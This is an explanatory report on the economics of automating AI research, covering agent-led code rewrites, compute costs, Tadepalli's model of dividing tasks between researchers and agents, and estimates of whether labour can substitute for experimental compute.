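Some of the largest savings come from rewriting existing software. METR (2026) reported in June that when progress is easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program, agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. Two later rewrites were well beyond that scale.

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. At $150 an hour, the engineer's wages for 11 eight-hour days would be $13,200, plus the cost of running Claude.

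GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by the newsletter Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work and put the AI bill at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

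As a rough guess, the engineer's time cost another $90,000, for a total of $210,000. A team of five working for a year would cost $1.5 million at the same wage. If four colleagues had each spent half their time helping, the total would rise to about $390,000, still far less than the team. The saving depends on one person's estimate of how long the old method would have taken, and it would shrink if the new code later needed a lot of repair.

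These jobs suited agents because the old program showed what the new one had to do, and engineers could compare the two automatically. The jobs also needed no large training runs. A research project with a $120,000 AI bill might need several times that for experiments, and it would have no finished program to check against.

### Cheaper models and scarcer chips

Agents become more competitive as model use gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. But a shortage of chips raises the value of every chip-hour an agent uses, and cheaper model use does little to reduce the cost of the agent's experiments.

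The example with two curves shows the size of each effect. It assumes that experiments make up 80 percent of the agent's cost, as in a typical NanoGPT run, and model use makes up the other 20 percent. It leaves out people's own experiments because they cost so little in that contest.

| Change | Cost saving from the agent | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,430 | $3,650 |
| Model use needs a tenth of the compute | $1,680 | $3,710 |
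| Each chip-hour is worth twice as much | $490 | $2,850 |
| Both | $750 | $3,230 |

Cutting the compute for model use by 90 percent raises the saving by less than a fifth, while doubling the value of chips cuts the saving by about two-thirds. Compute for model use would matter more for an agent that mostly reads and writes code, because model use would be nearly the whole cost.

The value of a chip-hour also varies within a company. Prime Intellect's first experiment used about 14,000 H200-hours, which would cost $35,000 even at the H100 price of $2.50 an hour. But it ran on chips that would otherwise have been idle, and it would have been much harder to justify if it had delayed an important training run.

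A shortage of compute can favour the agent if it needs fewer experiments than a person. At the rate EconoTimes gives for *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 would need about $43 of experiments to match the best human baseline's result with $100. If compute became twice as expensive, the agent's saving would grow from $57 to $114.

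## How people and agents divide the work when compute is fixed

After a laboratory decides how many chips to give its agents, it still has to divide tasks between the agents and people. In October 2026, Tadepalli used a model to work out the best division for a laboratory that can add neither researchers nor chips. The model also gives conditions under which AI progress would keep speeding up despite these limits.

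### Research as a set of tasks

Suppose research consists of 100 equally important tasks (Tadepalli uses infinitely many). A laboratory has L researchers, who can do any of the tasks, and agents, which can do only a share α of them. X is the total agent labour in researcher-equivalents, and equals the compute that runs agents multiplied by the research work each unit of compute produces.

On a task that agents can do, the total work is the sum of what people and agents do. Different tasks complement one another, so excellent code does little for a laboratory that chooses its experiments badly. Tadepalli therefore keeps σ, which here applies to tasks, between 0 and 1.

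The laboratory gets the most research by spreading its agents evenly over the tasks they can do and its people evenly over the others. Research capacity, the most research it can produce, is then:

$$R = \left[\alpha \left(\frac{X}{\alpha}\right)^{p} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\right)^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

Here p stands for (σ − 1)/σ. The formula holds as long as α is no higher than a threshold:

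$$\alpha^* = \frac{X}{L+X}$$

Above the threshold, capacity is simply L + X. With σ = 0.5, p is −1 and the long formula becomes:

$$R = \frac{1}{\alpha^2/X + (1-\alpha)^2/L}$$

This is a harmonic mean, like a car's average speed over a route. A car that covers half the distance at 60 km/h and half at 20 km/h averages 30 km/h, because it spends most of its time on the slow half.

Suppose there are 100 researchers (L = 100) and the agents can do as much work as 300 researchers (X = 300). Without agents, one person works on each of the 100 tasks, and capacity is 100. If agents can do half the tasks, each of those 50 gets the work of six researchers, two people work on each of the other 50, and capacity rises to 300.

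| Share agents can do (α) | Agent labour per task they can do | People per remaining task | Research capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 1.3 | 171 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 300 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 4 | 400 |

At the threshold, α = 0.75, every task gets the same amount of work. The laboratory is then using its 400 researcher-equivalents as well as it can, so raising α further adds nothing.

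### Where the people go

Below the threshold, all the researchers move to tasks that agents cannot do. At α = 0.25, a researcher who stayed on an automatable task would add to agents that already do the work of 12 people, while the other tasks have only 1.3 people each. As agents improve, the same 100 people concentrate on 75 tasks, then 50, then 25. None of them becomes redundant, because the tasks left to people are the ones that limit research progress.

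Above the threshold, some people go back to tasks that agents can do, because there are too few chips to run more agents. At α = 0.9, the agents alone would give each of their 90 tasks the work of 3.3 researchers, while the other ten tasks would have ten people each. The laboratory does better if 60 of its 100 people return to the agents' tasks, which again gives every task the work of four researchers.

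The fewer agents a laboratory can run, the sooner it reaches this point. With X = 50, people start to return once agents can do a third of the tasks. With X = 3,000, they start to return only once agents can do about 97 percent.

Running more agents helps much less when people still have many tasks to do. If X rises tenfold to 3,000 while α stays at 0.5, capacity increases only from 300 to 387. Each of the agents' tasks now gets the work of 60 researchers, but people's tasks still get two. Even unlimited agent labour could not raise capacity above 400, just as the car could not average more than 40 km/h however fast it covered the other half of its route. The general ceiling is:

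$$\bar{R} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* notes that only thousands of researchers now work on frontier AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. (GovAI is the research organisation where Tadepalli works.) These additions may increase capacity very little while some essential tasks still need people. If α were 0.26, the share of work that Claude led at Anthropic in August, unlimited agents would raise capacity by at most 83 percent at σ = 0.5. The limit may be lower because people still supervised the work that Claude led.

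### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Research improves the agents, which can then do more of it. Agents can improve in capability, which raises α, or in efficiency, which raises X. Efficiency includes doing a task better as well as doing it with fewer resources.

The next table uses the same example with more agent labour. Higher efficiency moves the laboratory right along a row, and higher capability moves it down a column.

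| Share agents can do (α) | X = 300 | X = 3,000 | Unlimited X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 171 | 177 | 178 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 387 | 400 |
| 0.75 | 400 | 1,231 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 2,703 | 10,000 |

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people do limit capacity. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the part of the work that does not speed up comes to determine the pace of the whole. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same agent labour over more tasks, and capacity stops at 400. Capacity can grow far beyond these limits only if both efficiency and capability improve.

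Both also have to improve fast enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Laboratories can collect each easy gain only once, and they have already removed duplicated text from their training data and found a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Tadepalli writes progress in AI technology, A, as:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here δ is a constant and R is the research capacity from the earlier formula. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent. AI progress then accelerates without more chips or people if both of these ratios are above 1:

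$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling on capacity doubles for the same increase in research. At a value of exactly 1, each doubling of research provides just enough improvement for the next doubling. Below 1, each doubling provides less than the next one needs, and growth slows.

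In this model, agents never take over every task, however advanced they become. Tadepalli considers the model unsuited to a world where AI has fully automated research.

### Agents that lower their own running cost

An agent can increase the supply of agent labour by improving the software it runs on. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its own kernels, the programs that do a model's arithmetic on the chips. This and Sol's other kernel work cut the cost of serving the model by 20 percent. A fast kernel can give slightly wrong results, so OpenAI also invested in tools that check that Sol's code is numerically correct.

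Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, monitored the training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. This work made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient.

Reducing the compute needed per unit of work by 20 percent lets the same chips do 25 percent more work. If the draft model's gain comes on top of this, and research agents benefit fully from both, the same compute provides about 1.44 times as much agent labour (1.25 × 1.15). In the example, X would rise from 300 to about 431, and capacity would rise by 1 percent at α = 0.25, 8 percent at α = 0.5 and 30 percent at α = 0.75. The same engineering work therefore increases capacity much more at a laboratory whose agents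 can already do most tasks.

Prices have fallen much faster than one would expect from these two gains. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or about 47 percent every quarter. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

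The price of a given level of performance falls 7- to 10-fold a year on games benchmarks and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics benchmarks. It falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A laboratory running its own model never paid that premium, so it gains no agent labour when the premium disappears.

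Cheaper hardware also contributes to falling prices, but it can't help a laboratory whose chips stay the same. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, separates the effect of hardware from that of better algorithms for open-weight models. Each year, hardware became about 1.3 times as cost-effective, and better algorithms cut the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score 3.22-fold (90 percent interval 1.54 to 6.75). Tadepalli uses the 3.22 figure for the algorithmic part of the decline.

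Even this gain might depend partly on extra training compute. Companies can save compute per use by training a small model for longer or training it on a larger one's output. With a fixed stock of chips, the laboratory would have to take the extra training compute from something else.

### Measuring the two returns

Tadepalli estimates both returns from how fast AI and its research inputs have grown. By this estimate, efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which multiplies it by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. The staff of frontier laboratories has grown at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year. The efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, which means that doubling all the research done so far makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

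The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ greatly. The last column shows the efficiency returns if each estimate were used alone.

| Basis of the estimate | Weight | Efficiency growth per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open-weight models | 1/2 | 3.22-fold | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 1/6 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 1/6 | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
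| Language-model improvements that help at any scale | 1/6 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The estimate based on running costs gets half the weight because it measures the efficiency of finished models, which Tadepalli needs. However, it covers few models over a short period. The other three estimates cover about a decade, but they measure training.

For the capability returns, Tadepalli had to find a substitute for α, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones agents can do. The substitute is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The formula is:

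$$r_C = \frac{k \times s \times g_h}{(1-\sigma) \times g_R} = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{0.39 \times 0.86}$$

With unrounded inputs, this comes to 3.45. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate (g_h) of 1.93 a year. The software share, s, is the part of that growth due to better algorithms rather than more training compute. The tail index, k, describes how quickly the amount of work falls as tasks get longer. At k = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon moves about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work to agents. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for σ, a value from an Epoch AI economic model, and g_R is the staff figure of 0.86.

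All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew them at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times.

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, only efficiency fell short. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 percent as a probability, because the ranges merely cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of cases, which is a firmer result.

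The rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether acceleration occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

Acceleration could also be very gradual. If the lower return is 1.07, each doubling of all past research eventually raises the growth rate of AI technology by only about 5 percent. In the model, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent acceleration, so Tadepalli suggests a government wanting to slow AI progress could target efficiency before capability.

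### The missing experiments

The model leaves out experimental compute, so it does not count the compute Sol used for hundreds of experiments on its draft model. In a real laboratory, those experiments would use chips that other work needs. Tadepalli acknowledges that this constraint may be one of the biggest obstacles to self-sustaining acceleration.

Tadepalli's appendix shows roughly how much the omission matters. Compute spending has grown 3.7-fold a year, much faster than staff, so a measure of research inputs that includes experiments grows at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. With the same efficiency progress, the efficiency returns drop from 1.07 to 0.80, and the condition fails. The capability returns drop to about 2.6, still well above 1. Tadepalli uses the higher growth rate only as the upper end of the range for the simulations.

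One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that they have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If an improvement halves the compute a training run needs, the laboratory can test twice as many ideas on models of the same quality. How much this helps depends on whether extra labour and more efficient small experiments can replace the largest ones.

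Past efficiency gains may also overstate what a laboratory could achieve with fixed chips, because some algorithms work much better in large training runs. In the research behind the lowest of the four estimates, most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with three times as much compute as the year before, and its old algorithms would have needed 3.3 times that larger amount to match it. At the previous year's scale, the new algorithms might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5.

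Davidson thinks the bias is small, because companies probably measure their algorithms every few months, before training compute has grown much. But Tadepalli's efficiency returns are so close to 1 that even a small bias could reverse the result.

The supply of chips is not fixed in practice, either. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) reports a 4.6-fold increase in the capacity to run agents and a 2.6-fold increase in overall compute capacity. Tadepalli holds compute constant because an intelligence explosion might happen too quickly for new chips to matter much. A laboratory that keeps adding chips can speed up its research even if the conditions in Tadepalli's model are not met, but it would have to keep adding them for the research to keep accelerating.

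### Researchers who cannot switch tasks

In the model, quantity can make up for quality within each task, but many weak researchers do not equal one excellent researcher overall. Tadepalli finds such substitution easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

The model also treats human researchers as identical, so an engineer whose coding work goes to agents can immediately choose research directions as well as anyone else. This assumption greatly affects the result. In the example with α = 0.5 and X = 300, suppose that 50 of the 100 people can do only the tasks that agents have learned. They stay on those tasks, bringing the labour there to 350. The other tasks still have one person each, and capacity is 175 instead of 300.

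Training or hiring could eventually close this gap, so a researcher's value depends on their skills. Evidence from shadow evaluations suggests that the tasks left to people would include designing and interpreting experiments, which not every good programmer does well.

The model may also underestimate agents that choose research directions better than the best people, because it treats superhuman judgement only as higher efficiency on a task that people can already do. Forecasts in which AI with exceptional research taste drives rapid progress therefore rely on a possibility that Tadepalli leaves out.

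### Task length as a measure of capability

How long a task takes a person only weakly predicts whether an agent can do it. A decision to cancel an experiment may take a researcher ten minutes and still need more judgement than a day of routine programming. At OpenAI, agents succeeded far more often at monitoring runs than at writing code to serve models. METR's tasks have automatic scoring and clear goals, so they resemble the work agents do best.

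There are few data on longer tasks. Tadepalli estimated k, which determines how much of the remaining work each doubling of the horizon automates, from METR tasks that take people more than four hours. Only 15 tasks with measured times were that long, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30 percent of the remaining work. The capability returns then fall to about 1.4, which is still just enough for acceleration.

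Anthropic's index provides a rough check on estimates based on time horizons. In the METR data, tasks longer than four hours make up 74 percent of working time, so an agent with a four-hour horizon would cover the other 26 percent. METR credited Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and Tadepalli's formula gives an agent with a 16-hour horizon a share of about 88 percent. But in Anthropic's index, Claude led only 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August.

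The capability returns depend on how fast the horizon grows, not on its current length, so this gap does not by itself undermine them. If agents in a real laboratory always manage tasks a quarter as long as METR measures, the growth rate is the same. The estimated returns would be too high if the gap were widening, for instance because agents were improving faster on test tasks than on real research. The capability condition would still hold if the returns were overstated threefold.

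More data from Anthropic would help settle this. Tadepalli's rates imply that the share of the company's research and development work led by Claude should rise from 26 percent in August 2026 to about 79 percent by February 2027, if the horizon keeps growing as fast as it has since 2023. A much lower figure would suggest that task length exaggerates how quickly agents are taking over research.

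## Whether more research labour can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the experiments that agents need to test their ideas. If agents made research labour abundant while experimental compute stayed the same, progress could speed up a great deal, provided the extra labour let the laboratory learn more from each experiment. Progress could also stall if thousands of agents had to wait for chips to run their experiments.

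How far research labour can replace experiments depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute. If σ is below 1, adding labour with compute fixed can raise output only up to a limit, but that limit can be high. With equal weights on the two inputs, unlimited labour multiplies output by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5, about 30 at σ = 0.83 and 512 at σ = 0.9. Tom Davidson of Forethought uses 0.83 as an illustration in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025).

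σ also affects whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips. Whitfill and Wu write the improvement of algorithms as:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\varphi} F^{\lambda}$$

A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort from labour and experimental compute together, and θ is a constant. λ allows for duplicated work, as in Tadepalli's model. φ describes how past progress affects the next discovery, and equals 1 − β in Tadepalli's notation. If an AI can fully replace a researcher, and better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it, growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

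| σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

Here γ is the weight of compute. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 implausible because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

At σ = 1, an explosion is possible but much harder to reach than at higher values. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute, and use that share for γ. This cuts the returns to research effort, λ/(1 − φ), to a third. GovAI reports their central estimates of these returns as 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. A third of that is 0.4 to 0.63, well short of the 1 needed for an explosion.

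### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices that laboratories had already made. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the size of σ determines how much more compute per worker a laboratory should have bought in response. The equation is:

$$\ln\frac{E}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly experimental compute per worker (E/H) responds to the wage relative to the price of compute (w/r). At σ = 2.58, a 10 percent rise in w/r raises compute per worker by 28 percent, while at σ = 0 it has no effect.

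The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year, although the years Whitfill and Wu list add up to only 25. They took some wage data from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI and the rest from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used chip rental rates adjusted for speed. The calculation compares each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies do not affect it.

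The estimate of σ is 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. Allowing for errors in the data, the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3.9.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that larger models may need larger experiments. In a second version, they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run:

$$N = x \times \frac{E}{T}$$

T is training compute, and x is the benefit of learning from smaller trials. If a trial one-thousandth the size of a full training run is informative enough, x is 1,000. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a range of about −0.9 to 0.7. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

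### Why the same data give opposite answers

Both estimates can come from the same purchases. In an invented example, wages stay the same over several years, the price of a chip-hour halves, and the compute needed for the largest models rises tenfold. The laboratory buys ten times as much experimental compute per worker.

| What the laboratory buys | Change in price | Change in quantity per worker | Implied σ |
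|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Half | 10 times | 3.3 |
| Near-frontier experiments | 5 times | None | 0 |

The laboratory bought many more chip-hours as they became cheaper, as it would if compute could replace labour. But it kept buying the same number of near-frontier experiments per worker even though each became five times as expensive, which is consistent with labour being unable to replace those experiments.

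The right calculation depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. Adding training compute to the equation lowers the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. Whitfill and Wu point out that the estimate should not change if raw compute is the right measure. This counts against the raw-compute calculation, but the other could be wrong as well.

### Problems with the data

The weakest data are for experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year.

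The ratio makes N constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, because experimental compute is set to a third of it. The estimate of −0.10 therefore comes from how staff numbers varied with prices at a given level of training compute, and contains no separate information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

Later estimates put only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute in final training runs, which suggests a ratio of experimental to training compute nearer 9:1 than 1:3. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for OLMo 3, a family of open models. A wrong ratio affects the estimates of σ only if the true ratio changed over time. If experimental compute per worker in the invented example had risen fourfold instead of tenfold, the two values of σ would be 2 and 0.57 instead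 of 3.3 and 0.

The staff numbers include everyone from researchers to salespeople. If sales and product teams grew faster than research teams, compute per researcher rose faster than compute per employee, and the estimate of 2.58 is too low.

Better algorithms create an error in the other direction if they also let each chip-hour of experiments do more, because the effective price of compute was then lower than its rental price. The corrected estimate of σ is (2.58 + s)/(1 + s), where s is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of wages relative to compute prices. If the two grew equally fast, σ falls to 1.79. This correction alone cannot bring σ below 1, however fast algorithms improved.

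Wages, model sizes and staff numbers also changed together over the same few years, so it is hard to isolate the effect of prices. For example, better researchers might both earn more and use more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation using only the price changes that local wages for skilled workers could explain. The table shows this and their other checks.

| Version of the calculation | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
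|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results in the last row qualitatively similar, but the σ of 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. In practice the difference may not matter much, because with equal weights a σ of 0.89 still lets labour raise output by a factor of about 300. The estimates for near-frontier experiments are more consistent, but they all rely on the same 1:3 ratio.

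These data include no research agents. Whitfill and Wu assume that people did all the research before 2025, and treat all workers as equal. Even a good estimate of how laboratories responded to past prices might not hold once agents multiply labour by a hundred. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

### Getting more from the same chips

Extra labour can save compute in several ways, such as through better choice of experiments. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human result with less than half the experimental resources, apparently by choosing experiments better, though only on small tasks.

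Stopping bad experiments early can save a similar amount of compute. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 trials of 100 chip-hours each, or 10,000 chip-hours. If agents watch the trials and stop the worst 80 after 20 chip-hours, the total falls to 3,600, and the laboratory can run nearly three times as many trials with the same compute. This works only if the agents can recognise a bad trial, but the agents in the shadow evaluations gave up on promising ideas too soon.

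Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports how much five current or former employees of leading AI companies thought such improvements might help. They were interviewed in March 2024, well before today's agents. They imagined replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour. The copies had their own compute, and compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate.

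| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Effect of smaller experiments | Effect of better design | Effect of having no bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than having no bugs | Less than having no bugs | 1.5 to 2 times |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times | 2 to 4 times | 2 to 5 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively" faster | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times |
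| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15 to 20% | 10 to 15% | 5% |

The last three columns give the speedup of the experimental part of a project. Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. Their estimates differed most on how much a company would gain from allocating its chips and staff better, which the table does not cover. One thought this would not matter very much, while another thought it could make a whole project 10 to 100 times as fast.

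The answers on the overall pace of progress can be compared with the formula's results. With equal weights and σ = 1, 900 times the labour gives √900, or 30, times the output. All five expected less than that, which implies a σ below 1. But if compute has a weight of two-thirds, σ = 1 gives only about 10 times the output, and the highest answer would imply a σ above 1. Forethought found the five through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress.

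The researchers also said that writing the code usually accounts for most of the cost of a small experiment. Epoch AI's 2024 interviews included the view that engineering is easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Together, these points suggest that agents would first greatly increase the number of small experiments.

Small experiments have produced many important methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute reported in the original papers. About half needed no more total compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model, and about half needed no more computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations. One modern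 chip running at a quarter of its peak speed could do that in less than two days.

Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations because they produce the same mathematical result more efficiently and need no full training run to confirm it. Some of these still need many chips for a short time, for example to test a way of splitting a model across machines.

Barnett counts only the experiments in published papers, so the totals omit failed attempts and most later tests on large models. For innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the typical one would take 10^24 operations by 2028, or more than a million chip-hours. Some of this growth may have occurred because researchers had more chips, and they could probably manage with fewer if they had to.

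### Methods that work only at scale

Many small experiments are a poor replacement for a large one if the best methods show little benefit in small models. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where that gain came from by removing individual techniques from small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the techniques they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

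They then trained models of several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM (the type of network that transformers replaced) needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer. At a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to the size of models in 2023 gives these estimates:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold |
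| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes, which help about equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |

The total is about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of its logarithm. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as to use. Some might even make a small model worse.

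Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found examples of this in their own small models. Techniques they expected to help at any scale made training up to 3.5 times as efficient. Techniques they expected to need more compute made the smaller models worse, and matched the standard method only as the models grew. One researcher Forethought interviewed suggested that training on human feedback may work for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but not for GPT-1 or GPT-2.

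Small experiments can mislead researchers about how to divide compute between model size and data. The influential paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended using extra compute mostly for larger models. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the 2020 paper's error partly to the small size of its models, but also to parameters omitted from the count and a badly chosen training setting. More careful work might have caught the last two problems without more chips.

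The transformer is a less clear example of a method that small trials would miss. Its advantage was already about eightfold in the small models, so a careful researcher would notice it but couldn't tell from that result alone how large the gain would become. A shortage of large experiments does the most harm when a method shows no benefit until it reaches a large scale.

Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Their study also stops at 2023 and covers only the main training run. Agents may find it easier to improve methods used after training, or the software that runs finished models.

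### The evidence from history

Critics of the compute bottleneck view argue that history rules out a low σ. By their rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while labour at the frontier has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Compute per researcher has therefore risen at least 10,000-fold.

If σ were 0.5, such an increase would have made additional compute nearly worthless. Under the formula, the value of all compute relative to all labour would have fallen 10,000-fold, so if compute had started with half the budget, its share should now be about 0.01 percent. AI companies actually spend around two-thirds of their research money on compute.

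Defenders of the bottleneck reply that we should count only near-frontier experiments. Suppose a useful experiment needs 1 percent of the compute of the largest training run. A laboratory with experimental compute equal to three of the largest runs could then do 300 experiments in either 2014 or 2024. The number of experiments per researcher would not have risen, and companies would have to keep buying compute just to stop it from falling. This defence of a low σ works only if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models.

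GovAI calls the evidence on this mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and more research might improve those predictions. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better predictions would raise x, which they treat as fixed. If agents learned to get the same information from trials a tenth of the size, the laboratory could run ten times as many on the same chips. Labour would then replace compute, even though σ between labour and experiments was still close to zero.

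GovAI also argues that faster research is plausible because progress would slow dramatically with only a tenth as many researchers. But that slowdown would be even sharper if σ were low than if it were high. With equal weights, cutting labour by 90 percent reduces output to 18 percent of its former level at σ = 0.5 and to 43 percent at σ = 2. Adding labour, however, raises output much less at σ = 0.5 than at σ = 2. Heavy reliance on today's researchers is therefore weak evidence of what ten times as many would achieve.

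Time can limit research even when a laboratory has enough chips. If each experiment takes two weeks and depends on the result of the last, the laboratory can complete only 26 in a year. With more labour, it can choose each experiment better or split the problem into parts that run in parallel, but some discoveries may have to be made in order.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves an algorithm. Random budgets would avoid the main problem with company data, which is that compute, wages and model sizes all rose together. They also suggest testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could run these tests at the frontier, because each test would need a frontier training run.

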